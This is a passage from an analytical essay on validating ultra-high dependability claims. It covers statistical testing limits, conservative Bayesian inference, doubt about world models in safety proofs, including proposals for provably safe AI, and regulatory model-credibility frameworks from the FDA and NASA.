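Two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, judged that their basic message still held, but they objected to readers who had credited them with a fixed limit, such as 10⁻⁴ failures per demand. What engineers can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence, and a nuclear protection system with a few lines of code is very different from an air traffic control network.

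### The same arithmetic on the road

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, applied the rule to automated cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that an automated car does no worse takes

ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because it requires about 96 deaths. Injuries are about 70 times as frequent as deaths, so the corresponding failure-free distance for them is only about 4 million miles.

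Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five American metropolitan areas, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, close to the 275 million miles. Its figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, where human drivers would have had about 58. The 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate is 2.9 such crashes per 100 million miles, about a seventh of the human rate of 21. This is strong evidence that the cars cause less serious harm than human drivers do on those streets.

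Waymo's comparison is weaker evidence about deaths alone, since it groups them with serious injuries. A single death would raise the required distance from 275 to 435 million miles. The national rate of 1.09 also includes motorways and country roads, whereas the taxis drive only on pre-mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026). Miles driven with earlier software count towards the present version only if the updates made nothing worse. Waymo added roughly 50 million miles between March and June, and at that pace it would take more than 40 years to reach 8.8 billion.

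### What a proof changes

A proof lets engineers look for broken assumptions, which are more frequent than accidents. The robot's proof shows that it cannot hit anyone while its assumptions hold, so every collision requires a broken assumption. To show from ordinary trips that collisions happen on fewer than one trip in 100,000, engineers need 300,000 trips without a collision. If they stage stops on an empty track, 3,000 stops without weak braking show that it happens on fewer than one stop in 1,000. Suppose somebody steps in front of the robot on one trip in 100. Collisions due to weak braking then happen on fewer than one trip in 100,000, as long as people are no more likely to appear where the floor is slippery. The assumption that people stand still needs its own evidence.

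This is still counting, and the rule of three and the scenario bounds for widened models still apply. Measuring how close each stop came to breaking the assumption brings a larger gain. Suppose 100 stops average 1.30 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.06, which puts the assumed minimum of 1 m/s² five standard deviations below the average. If wear then lowers the average to 1.20, nine stops are enough to show a drop of five standard errors. If the stops follow a normal curve, an engineer who only counted those below 1 m/s² would typically wait for about 2,300 stops before seeing one.

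To turn a margin into a probability, engineers have to assume a shape for the part of the distribution where they have no data.

| How engineers use the 100 stops | Chance that a stop falls below 1 m/s² |
|---|---|
| Count failures (there were none) | At most 3%, with 95% confidence |
| Fit a normal curve | 1 in 3.5 million |
| Fit a logistic curve with the same average and spread | 1 in 8,700 |

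The two curves differ by a factor of 400 at 1 m/s² but look similar near the average. If the logistic curve is correct, 100 stops will typically favour it over the normal curve by only about four to one. Neither curve allows for a separate cause of weak braking. If one stop in 1,000 happens on a patch of oil, there is a 90% chance that none of the 100 stops will include one, and both curves will then understate the danger.

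Margins also require a quantity that varies smoothly. Littlewood and Strigini note that mechanical engineers can build a part to withstand more stress than it will meet because they know the stress and the part responds to it continuously. Software usually lacks both properties, and a particular combination of inputs can make it fail with no near misses beforehand. Engineers working on the robot can therefore use proof for the braking software, where margins are of little use, and measure margins on the brakes and the floor, whose physical behaviour no proof can guarantee. For an AI agent that sends messages or files, much of the world model may concern matters without margins, such as whether a recipient is authorised to read a document.

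### Starting from the belief that there is no fault

Testing has more effect if the engineers already have good reason to believe that the system contains no dangerous fault at all. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, argue that this explains how the certification of aircraft software works in practice. Let f be the probability that the software is fault-free, and q the chance that it fails on a given flight if it is not. The chance that it survives n flights is

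f + (1 − f)(1 − q)ⁿ

The first term does not shrink as n grows. If f is 0.99, the software has at least a 99% chance of surviving any number of flights. By contrast, software known to fail once in a million flights would almost certainly have failed during the 62 million flights that the Airbus A320 series had made by the time of the paper.

Certifiers also want some protection in case the software has a fault. Flight tests may provide only 1,000 flights, while all the aircraft of one type may make 10⁸ or more. Rushby and colleagues suggest that the tests need to justify only the first six months of flights by a small fleet. If those months pass without failure, they help to justify the next six months with a larger fleet, though the first passengers still fly on the least evidence. With f at 0.9 and the worst possible q, r flights without failure give at least a 97% chance that the next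 r will also be free of failure, compared with 50% for the observer with no prior opinion.

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, turns this kind of belief into a bound on the probability that the next trial fails. A full Bayesian analysis requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which experts find very hard to supply. *Conservative Bayesian inference* needs only one or two numbers and assumes the worst about the rest. Suppose an expert is 90% sure that a system is fault-free and will say nothing about the other 10%. The system then passes n trials.

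1. Put the whole 10% on a single failure rate z. Bishop and colleagues prove that spreading it over several rates cannot make the answer worse.
2. Bayes' theorem gives the chance of failure on the next trial: 0.1 z(1 − z)ⁿ / (0.9 + 0.1(1 − z)ⁿ).
3. Find the z that makes this largest. A high rate would almost certainly have caused a failure already, and a very low one does little harm. The worst value is about 1.04/n.
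4. At that value, (1 − z)ⁿ is about 0.354, and the chance of failure comes to about 0.04/n.

The same calculation for other degrees of belief shows how much the prior matters.

| Prior belief that there is no fault | Worst-case chance of failure on the next trial | Clean trials needed to reach one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1/n | 1,100,000 |
| 50% | 0.28/n | 280,000 |
| 90% | 0.039/n | 39,000 |
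| 99% | 0.0037/n | 3,700 |

For the observer with no prior opinion, the figure is about 1/n, so the 90% belief has the same effect as running 25 times as many trials. For the aviation target of 10⁻⁹, this belief reduces the requirement to about 39 million hours. It is still impossible to accumulate that many hours before the first flight, but 1,000 aircraft in constant use would accumulate them in four and a half years.

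Believing only that the failure rate is low does not help in the same way. If an expert is 99% sure that the rate is below 0.0005 and says nothing more, the worst-case figure never falls below 0.0005, however many trials the system passes. The most pessimistic prior consistent with this belief puts all of that 99% probability at exactly 0.0005.

Multiplying the bound for the next trial also greatly underestimates the worst-case chance of a whole lifetime without failure. After n clean trials, this calculation gives (1 − 0.039/n)¹⁰⁰ⁿ, or about a 2% chance of no failure in the next 100n. The true worst case is about 90%, because the system is probably fault-free, in which case it will never fail. Bishop and colleagues warned that each question needs its own worst-case prior. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad,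 2025) extends the method by deriving explicit worst-case probabilities of future operation without failure.

### Where the 90% could come from

Bishop and colleagues think an expert could reasonably believe a system is free of faults if it does something simple, has a simple design and has had some formal verification. They think this belief is easier to support than a claim that a complex system has faults but will almost never fail, because people judge extreme probabilities badly.

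A track record is another possible source. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) consider a development method that has succeeded on all of its n previous projects. An observer who started with no opinion should expect the next project to succeed with probability

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

Eight successes out of eight therefore give 90%, and 98 out of 98 give 99%. But the earlier projects have to resemble the new one, and there is no accepted measure of similarity. A project also counts as a success only if its system was free of dangerous faults, which takes years of use to find out. Rushby and colleagues propose asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a given set of requirements would ever fail because of a flaw those requirements were meant to prevent. They would then check the answers against systems in service.

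A formal proof should raise the figure, but nobody knows by how much. In their 2011 review, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody collects data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. In his thesis, *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (2016), Zhao separates the doubts about a proof into errors in the proving software and errors in the formal specification. He also distinguishes the share of perfect systems in a population from an expert's confidence in one particular system. A good track record is evidence about the share, but someone still has to argue that the new system is typical of the population.

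The same reasoning applies to a world model if "fault-free" means that nothing the model rules out will ever happen in the operating regime. Each real stop that agrees with the model then counts as a clean trial. But a 90% belief that the model is fault-free is much harder to justify, because a program is finite and stays the same until somebody changes it, while a warehouse can change overnight with a new detergent or a leaking forklift. If Krentsel and colleagues are right about open environments, it may not be sensible to believe that a model is fault-free.

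A weaker belief is more plausible. Zhao's thesis develops the idea of *quasi-perfection*, a failure probability below some tiny value ε. If engineers are 90% sure that their model is wrong on no more than a fraction ε of stops, the worst-case chance that it is wrong on the next one is about

ε + 0.04/n

With ε at 10⁻⁷, 40,000 failure-free stops bring this to about 1.1 in a million. Evidence for the 90% might include a physical lower limit on friction for the permitted floors, a reliable way of keeping the robot off all other floors, and similar models that have proved accurate in similar warehouses.

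The available record suggests a much lower figure for models that AI systems write. About 21% of the game models that Djaffal and colleagues tested matched their reference exactly. A prior belief of 21% gives a bound of 0.69/n, nearly 18 times as large as the bound for 90%. An inexact match is not always dangerous, and human review should improve the odds. But eight successful models by the same language model would not justify 90% if the warehouses were all dry, because all eight models could omit water.

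### When clean trials do not count

Every formula here assumes that the trials are independent, that conditions stay the same and that someone recognises each failure. Ladkin (2015) examines these assumptions in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, after finding that the guidance in the international safety standard IEC 61508 did not explain them well enough for non-experts.

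Trials are most plausibly independent when a system returns to the same starting state after every use, as some nuclear protection systems do. When an operating system runs for weeks, its state depends on what it did earlier. Ladkin suggests counting everything from start-up to shutdown as one trial, which turns 10⁸ hours of records into far fewer trials. The robot's stops depend on one another because they share a floor. If a mopped floor stays wet for twenty stops, 3,000 consecutive stops may amount to only 150 independent trials, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 2%.

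Small differences in conditions can also matter. Some critical software has a maintenance mode in which it stops doing its normal job, and a rare combination of inputs can switch that mode on. Years of failure-free operation at a site where the combination never occurs are not evidence that the software will work at a site where it does. Developers also don't always know what their software depends on. In another of Ladkin's cases, a developer assured assessors that a program did not use satellite positioning. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

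A repair also changes the conditions, and it can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993).

Unnoticed failures weaken the bound. If testers notice only a share d of failures, the rule of three becomes 3/(dn), so noticing half of them doubles the bound. Measuring the braking rate at every stop also helps testers notice failures, because weak braking then appears in the log even when nobody was standing in the way.

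Faster computers can run enormous numbers of simulated tests. The 2011 review warns that doubt then shifts to the correctness of the software that runs the tests and judges the results. With a world model, the simulator's accuracy is also in doubt, so simulated stops do not count as failure-free trials on the real floor.

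## Whether doubt about the model limits every guarantee

A proof can show that a risk is far smaller than any practical number of tests could show. Suppose engineers prove that the robot injures someone on at most one stop in a billion. That figure holds only if the argument behind it, including its world model, is sound. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that the chance of a hidden flaw in an argument may be much larger than one in a billion, in which case most of the risk comes from the possibility of a flaw.

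### Adding the doubt to the proved figure

Let X mean that harm occurs and A that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

The proof gives only P(X | A), which is 10⁻⁹ per stop here. Suppose the robot's model has a 10⁻³ chance of being wrong, and that a robot with a wrong model injures someone on one stop in 100, perhaps because the model leaves out wet floors. The second term is then 10⁻² × 10⁻³, so the total risk is about 10⁻⁵ per stop, ten thousand times the proved figure. Tightening the proved bound to 10⁻¹² would barely change this total. But a proved bound of 1% would stay at about 1% after the same correction, so doubt about the model mainly affects claims of very low risk.

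A robot with a wrong model would almost certainly injure someone within 1,000 stops. The chance of an injury over that period is therefore about 10⁻³, the chance that the model is wrong, rather than the 10⁻² given by multiplying the risk per stop, 10⁻⁵, by 1,000. But if 1,000 robots share the model and it is wrong, they are all dangerous at the same time.

Ord and colleagues divide the soundness of an argument into three parts:

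P(A) = P(T) P(M | T) P(C)

Suppose there is a 99.99% chance that the background theory is adequate, a 99% chance that the model is adequate, and a 99.9% chance that the calculations are correct. The argument then has about a 1.11% chance of being unsound. A computer-checked proof that made calculation errors almost impossible would lower this only to 1.01%, because most of the doubt is about the model.

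In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, physicists understood the theory but left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because the theory itself lacked radioactive heating, which nobody then knew about.

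### Where the chance of a flaw comes from

Ord and colleagues collect some error rates from science and medicine.

| Kind of error | How often it occurs |
|---|---|
| Retraction of a biomedical paper | 0.006% on record, but an estimated 0.1% to 1% if all journals received the scrutiny of the top ones |
| Wrong drug dose in hospital | 1% to 2% |
| Flawed statistical result in *Nature* or the *British Medical Journal* | About 11%, mostly from rounding and copying |
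| Errors in spreadsheets in real use | About 88% |

These figures are reason to take the risk of a flaw seriously, but they don't show how large that risk is for a particular safety proof. They differ by a factor of more than 10,000, and many of the errors were harmless. Retraction counts also exclude errors that nobody noticed.

*Algebraic World Model* (2026), a closer comparison, describes an AI system that infers formal models of games and proves that certain outcomes are impossible in them. By checking every relevant move in the game software, the researchers could extend five of six such proofs to the original games. Six proofs are too few to estimate a failure rate, and nobody can check every possible event in a warehouse. The paper also cites a model that can reproduce every sampled move and still lose because it lacks a key rule.

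Any estimate of the chance of a flaw is therefore partly a judgement. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that this is normal in risk management. The engineers who worried about the space shuttle *Challenger* also had no large statistical trials to draw on, but someone still had to decide whether to launch.

Ord and colleagues apply their argument to itself. Suppose a report gives a risk of 10⁻⁹, their method raises it to 10⁻⁶, and there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong. The combined estimate is still about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the report's figure.

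They also answer the objection that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that it won't cause a catastrophe. They reply that, without a plausible mechanism for a catastrophe, dropping the pencil seems no more dangerous than holding on to it. The robot's engineers cannot use that reply, because everyone knows how a moving robot can hurt people.

### What happened with particle colliders

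Before physicists started the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), some people feared that it might produce "strange matter" that would convert the Earth into more of itself. A 1999 analysis put the risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. It relied on the fact that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the stars we observe. The analysis took about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had a 10⁻⁴ chance of error, the argument had about a 0.3% chance of containing an error.

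In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the safety case. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be alive to observe its absence if the Earth had been destroyed. They corrected for this and still put the risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹² per year. Experts can therefore miss an important flaw in an argument whose conclusion is still true.

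Ord and colleagues then consider the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, where the main fear was of black holes. Destroying the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people. If society accepts at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, then

P(X | not A) P(not A) ≤ 1,000 / (6.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁷

Even if the safety argument had only a 10⁻⁴ chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues saw no good basis for such a low figure and concluded that the LHC's safety report should not be the final word.

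This is the weakest step in their case. A flaw in a safety argument is not itself evidence of danger, so a physicist who already thought the disaster extremely unlikely could defend a figure well below 0.15%. But the safety case would then rest on that earlier belief, which would need its own support. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, a co-author of the LHC's black-hole analysis, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, but no physicist can be that sure of not having made a mistake.

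### Lowering the doubt

A second argument helps if it can hold even if the first fails. The black-hole analysis has three arguments. Tiny black holes should evaporate at once. If they did not, they should keep their electric charge, and those produced by cosmic rays would then be as dangerous to the Earth as those from a collider. If both claims were wrong, any black holes that could quickly consume the Earth would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

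If the robot's engineers had two independent safety arguments, each with a 10⁻³ chance of being unsound, both would be unsound with probability 10⁻⁶. With the same one-in-100 chance of injury, the doubt would add only 10⁻⁸ to the injury risk per stop. But if a tenth of the possible flaws affect both arguments, both are unsound with a probability of about 10⁻⁴, and the doubt adds 10⁻⁶. Two teams that prove the robot safe from the same dry-floor data have this problem. A better second argument would be that the robot's soft bumper prevents injury even at 2 m/s, because that does not depend on the floor.

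Tests can also reduce the doubt. If someone is 99.9% sure that the model has no dangerous fault, and the system then makes 1,000 stops under working conditions without a dangerous failure, the conservative method from the previous section gives a worst-case risk of about 4 × 10⁻⁷ on the next stop. This is much lower than 10⁻⁵ but still hundreds of times the proved figure.

Run-time monitoring lowers the chance of harm when the model is wrong, if the warning comes early enough. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving a system for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again. This would catch a wrong model only if the new verification includes fresh measurements, since repeating the same proof would give the same result.

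### Can anyone validate a model of an open system?

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, argue more broadly that nobody can verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system. They use "verify" to mean "establish as true", which they say is possible only in a closed system, such as mathematics. Natural systems are open. Scientists never know all the inputs, they average over fine detail, and even their measurements depend on assumptions.

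Different models can make the same predictions, and errors can cancel out unnoticed. Oreskes and colleagues therefore say that agreement with data can only *confirm* a model, meaning make it more probable.

Oreskes and colleagues are especially critical of a practice in hydrology. Modellers fit a model to half their data, compare it with the other half, and call it "verified" if it agrees. Usually it does not agree at first, so the modellers adjust it again, and the second half of the data becomes part of the fitting. Oreskes and colleagues call the result "forced empirical adequacy".

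Their logic is sound, but it rules out only certainty. They accept that more observations, and more varied ones, make it less likely that a model is flawed, so a guarantee with a stated probability could still be possible. Possible rival models, such as those of the simple machine with and without friction, are a harder problem because they make that probability uncertain too.

Parker (2017), in *Let's not confirm (or falsify) our models*, argues that scientists should test hypotheses about a model, such as whether it is adequate for a particular purpose, rather than the model itself. The robot's model treats braking as perfectly constant, which engineers know is false. They can still ask whether people who use the model to set speed limits on the permitted floors will almost always choose safe limits.

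This is a more useful question, but a safety proof is a demanding purpose. Suppose a robot brakes at 1.0 m/s² after a reaction time of 0.2 s, but its model uses 1.1 m/s² and 0.29 s. At the robot's usual speed of 2 m/s, the errors nearly cancel, and the model correctly predicts a stop in 2.4 m. At 3 m/s, it predicts 4.96 m, but the robot needs 5.1 m, so the model is unsafe for proofs about higher speeds.

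Adequacy can also be hard to judge. Parker acknowledges in *Model Evaluation* that limited observations and opaque models sometimes prevent confident conclusions about a model's quality. Wallis (2026) adds in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling* that the test may work badly when different people generate and use the data. For example, a laboratory that publishes friction measurements for floor cleaners may not know that someone will use the data to prove a robot safe.

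Parker's view does not remove the doubt that Ord and colleagues describe, because their formula already requires theories and models to be adequate rather than exactly true. It does, however, make the doubt easier to investigate, because instead of asking whether their model is true in general, engineers need only ask whether the braking rate could fall below the assumed minimum on a permitted floor.

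### The dispute over provably safe AI

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose building artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks) so that it provably meets requirements people specify. They argue that this will soon be technically feasible and is the only path to guaranteed control.

Sceptics object that proofs apply to symbols, that models of the physical world are approximate, and that nobody can measure the world's starting state in enough detail. The most serious threats involve human bodies and societies, which are especially hard to model. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

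The best answer is that a proof often needs only a bound, not a detailed simulation. Omohundro gives the example of a mass m on a spring of stiffness k, which obeys ma = −kx, where a is the acceleration and x the distance from rest. Its energy is

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

where v is the speed and direction of motion. The energy changes at the rate v(ma + kx), which is zero. The mass can therefore never move further than √(2E/k) from rest, however long it swings. To prove this, an engineer needs an upper limit on the starting energy and a lower limit on the stiffness, but not the exact starting position. The robot's proof works in the same way, with a lower limit on braking.

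The spring example shows that strong proofs don't always require detailed simulation and complete data. But the bound on the spring fails if someone pushes the mass, and no comparable law limits what a reader will do after a persuasive message. *AI and World Models* (2026) notes that a model able to veto every harmful output of an AI system would have to forecast the human social world as well as the physical one.

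In DNA synthesis, the difficulty of a proof depends on the property to be proved. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that proving a sequence safe for humans would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Proving that a machine's software rejects every sequence on a list of known pathogens is much easier, but the proof gives no protection against a pathogen missing from the list. Dalrymple and colleagues' own example, an AI system that can verify that any given sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a chosen limit, is more ambitious than checking a list, and Hatfield-Dodds's objection seems right about it.

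### Known physics and provable designs

Omohundro also argues that physicists already know the laws that matter for everyday technology. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Omohundro, note that quantum gravity appears irrelevant to present AI systems, and they would require a system to stay within conditions where the known laws are accurate. This is a good reason to put P(T), the probability that the theory is adequate, close to 1, but a much weaker reason to trust the model. The robot hit someone because its engineers left a wet floor out of the model, not because the physical theory was wrong. Engineers also still have to measure the grip of a worn tyre on dirty concrete, because nobody can calculate it from the laws of particle physics.

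Omohundro's more persuasive reply is that engineers can design systems to be provably secure against a specified class of attackers, and don't have to prove arbitrary systems safe. For example, they can design a system so that those attackers provably cannot extract a secret cryptographic key. This works well for software and parts of computer hardware, where the designers control most of what matters. They can extend that control to the physical world by putting barriers around a robot or restricting it to certain floors.

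Doubt remains about attacks outside the specified class and about differences between the design and the machine. In a Rowhammer attack, a program repeatedly accesses some memory cells until bits in neighbouring cells flip. A proof that assumes memory cells keep their contents does not cover this attack. Somebody also has to check that the factory built the chip described in the proof, which may require physical inspection.

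### Has the problem only moved?

Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, supports formal verification as part of a broader set of methods. But in the talk, Hatfield-Dodds objects that proposals like guaranteed-safe AI only shift the problem to convincing people that the world model matches reality closely enough. On this view, developers might do better to spend the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why.

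Moving a problem can make it easier, though. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are simpler than a policy for playing it well. Similarly, an inspector can measure a floor's friction far more easily than predict every decision of a large neural network, and can reuse the measurement when the network changes. This reply works when the world model is simpler than the AI system and people can test it separately. If the model has to predict how a whole society will respond to the system, the reply fails, because that may be as hard as the original problem. Threat modelling is also limited, since people list only the threats they can imagine, but at least it doesn't attach a figure like 10⁻⁹ to the result.

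Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. This helps with known alternatives, such as several possible friction values, but Ord and colleagues note that no argument can fully account for the possibility that it is itself flawed. Engineers could add a "something else" hypothesis with a probability of 10⁻³. The verifier could not calculate the robot's behaviour under that hypothesis, so it would have to assume the worst, and no guarantee could be stronger than 10⁻³. This would prevent an exaggerated claim, but it would not justify a guarantee of 10⁻⁹.

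Their argument that an AI could reliably carry out dangerous plans only in a predictable world works against anyone who thinks the world is too chaotic to predict at all. It doesn't show that a safety guarantee is possible. Such an AI could correct its course as it went along instead of predicting everything in advance. It would also need only one plan that works, whereas a guarantee has to cover every plan the system might follow.

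Their remaining reply, that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, is correct. Ord and colleagues' formula applies just as much to a safety case that relies on testing. Doubt about assumptions is therefore a reason to distrust any method that claims an extremely small risk without similarly strong evidence for its assumptions, but not a reason to reject proofs in particular.

Imperfect models can still make people much safer. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. Engineers achieved this without a complete model of rivers, traffic or steel. But the 0.4% figure comes from real bridges, including those whose designers had made mistakes, so it already reflects the effects of modelling errors, whereas a failure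 rate proved from a model leaves out the chance that the model is wrong.

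## What regulators accept as enough validation

Regulators and safety agencies have to decide when an imperfect model is good enough, because otherwise medical devices, spacecraft and driverless cars would never go into use. Their usual term is *credibility*, which means that the evidence justifies trusting a model's predictions for one stated use. The evidence has to be stronger when a mistake would do more harm, or when the decision depends mostly on the model.

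### The scheme for medical devices

In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published V&V 40, a standard for judging the credibility of models of medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) followed this standard in guidance it completed in November 2023. The guidance applies to models derived from physics or biological mechanisms, but not to stand-alone statistical or machine-learned models.

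Pathmanathan (2024), in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, explains the guidance in nine steps. The robot's engineers could follow them like this:

1. State the *question of interest*. It should be a narrow question about the real world. "Is the robot safe?" is too broad, but "Will it stop within 2.5 m on the permitted floors with up to 100 kg on board?" would do.
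2. State the *context of use*, meaning what the model will contribute to the answer and what other evidence there will be. For example, the model predicts stops at every load, and staged stops check the heaviest one.
3. Assess the *model risk*, the possibility that the model leads to a wrong decision that harms someone.
4. Choose which evidence to collect.
5. Set a goal for each piece of evidence, with higher goals for higher risk.
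6. Explain why the planned evidence will be enough if the results come out as expected. The FDA recommends showing it the plan at this point.
7. Carry out the plan.
8. Judge whether the actual results support the stated use.
9. Report on the model's credibility separately from the results of the simulations.

Model risk in step 3 has two parts. *Decision consequence* is how serious the outcome of a wrong decision would be. The digital-medicine society DiMe summarises *model influence* as the weight of the model's evidence relative to the other evidence. The model's influence is low if the engineers stage hundreds of stops and use it only to choose which ones, and high if they rely on a proof and stage hardly any. The possible injury is the same in both cases.

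For step 5, Pathmanathan gives the example of how many samples to test: one, several but too few for statistics, or a statistically relevant number. For the robot, that might mean testing one machine, three or thirty. The guidance doesn't specify which grade a given risk requires or set any required level of credibility. The decision at step 8 depends on engineering and clinical judgement.

A manufacturer that misses one of its own goals may still argue, sometimes reasonably, that the results are adequate. For example, if the model predicts a stop within 1.5 m and the limit is 2.5 m, an error of 20% instead of the planned 10% makes no difference. But a company that has spent a year on a model has an incentive to find such an argument, so it helps to have the plan on record, as step 6 requires, before anyone knows the results.

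V&V 40 implicitly assumes that engineers will compare the model with new, well-controlled bench tests. The FDA's framework also accepts evidence from living subjects, patient populations and the model's general plausibility. It even lets a good fit to the data used to set the model's constants replace a separate validation test. That seems too lenient for a safety proof, because a straight line fitted to the simple machine's data would provide such evidence, yet it predicts too much work at high effort.

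### Virtual patients in place of animals

In January 2008 the FDA accepted a computer simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova as a substitute for the animal trials that developers used to run before testing artificial pancreas controllers on people. An artificial pancreas gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies make almost none. It combines a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and a controller that calculates the dose. Too much insulin causes *hypoglycaemia*, blood glucose so low that a person may lose consciousness.

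The simulator had 300 virtual patients, with 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. According to *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Dalla Man and Cobelli, 2009), the developers used data from real people so that key features of the virtual patients' metabolism would vary as much as they do in the real population. The simulator also reproduced the errors of three commercial glucose sensors and the insulin delivery of two pumps. The developers compared simulated glucose swings with those of people with type 1 diabetes during test-meal experiments and judged the match adequate.

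The FDA accepted the simulator only for preclinical tests of certain insulin treatments, including automatic controllers. A controller still had to go through human trials before it could become a product. According to slides by Cobelli (2022), one of the developers, the first permissions for such trials came in April and May 2008 and were based entirely on simulation. The University of Virginia said that skipping the animal trials cut development from several years to six months.

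Cobelli's slides also show a separate organisation, the Jaeb Center, holding a full copy of the simulator for virtual trials of a research consortium's controllers. This separation is useful because a designer with unlimited access to every virtual patient could tune a controller to those patients' quirks, much as a planner exploits errors in a learned model.

Trials in people then showed that the simulator underestimated the risk of hypoglycaemia, the most important danger of insulin. *The university of Virginia/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator matches the glucose traces* (2014) reports that hypoglycaemia was much more frequent in real patients under automatic control than in the virtual ones.

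The simulator's developers revised it in 2013. They made the body's use of glucose rise more steeply when glucose is low, and added glucagon, a hormone that raises blood glucose. They reported that the new version matched glucose readings from a clinical trial. A 2018 version extended the simulation from a single meal to a whole day, during which a patient's response to insulin can change.

The FDA's original acceptance of the simulator still looks reasonable. The simulator only had to be about as good as animal trials for deciding whether a small human trial could begin, and staff in such a trial can give a patient sugar when glucose falls. If the FDA had instead let patients take a controller straight home because of a proof, based on the 2008 simulator, that it would rarely cause hypoglycaemia, the same modelling error would have affected patients with no staff monitoring them.

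### NASA's standard

NASA wrote its rules for models after the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of foam had struck the wing at launch. During the flight, engineers used a program called Crater to assess possible damage to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, although the program's test data came from debris hundreds of times smaller than the foam. Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick, but the engineers discounted the result because the program had overestimated damage in earlier tests.

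The current version of NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) contains 43 requirements and is mandatory only where a programme or office formally adopts it. To help managers decide how strictly to apply it, NASA considers both how much the model influences a decision and the consequence of getting that decision wrong. In the table, "full" means the model is a clear candidate for meeting every requirement, "discretion" means managers and NASA's technical authority decide, and a dash means there is no strong reason to apply the standard.

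| Model's influence on the decision | Negligible harm | Minor | Moderate | Significant | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling (no other evidence) | – | Discretion | Full | Full | Full |
| Significant | – | Discretion | Discretion | Full | Full |
| Moderate | – | Discretion | Discretion | Discretion | Full |
| Minor | – | – | – | Discretion | Discretion |
| Negligible | – | – | – | – | Discretion |

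A death or permanent disability counts as catastrophic. A robot that relies on its proof alone would therefore belong in the top right corner. Ample tests of the real robot in the real warehouse would move it to the bottom row, because the decision would then depend mainly on those tests.

A model can meet the requirements and still be inaccurate. Under NASA's suggested method, engineers grade the model and its results from 0 to 4 on eleven factors, such as the origin of the data and the independence of the reviewers, and report the grades to whoever makes the decision. NASA advises against combining the grades, so good paperwork cannot make up for missing tests.

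| Grade | What engineers compared the model with | How much of the operating regime the tests span | Outputs that agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The real system in its operating environment | All of it | All |
| 3 | The real system in a representative environment | A significant part | All the important ones |
| 2 | A representative system | Some points within it | Some of the important ones |
| 1 | No measurements, but the concept suits the problem | None | None |
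| 0 | Insufficient evidence | – | – |

For grades 2 to 4, engineers may also compare the model with a more detailed model that has itself earned the same grade.

Each project defines what counts as agreement. NASA's minimum is that the predicted and measured ranges overlap, which is much weaker than conformance. If the model predicts stopping distances of 2.2 to 2.4 m and the measured distances are 2.3 to 2.9 m, the ranges overlap, but a proof from the model that the robot stops within 2.5 m would not hold for the real robot.

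Another factor is how familiar the proposed use is. To get the top grade, the use must fall inside the validation domain and be nearly identical to earlier uses. A model that nobody has used before can score at most 1, however good its data are.

### Simulation in the approval of automated vehicles

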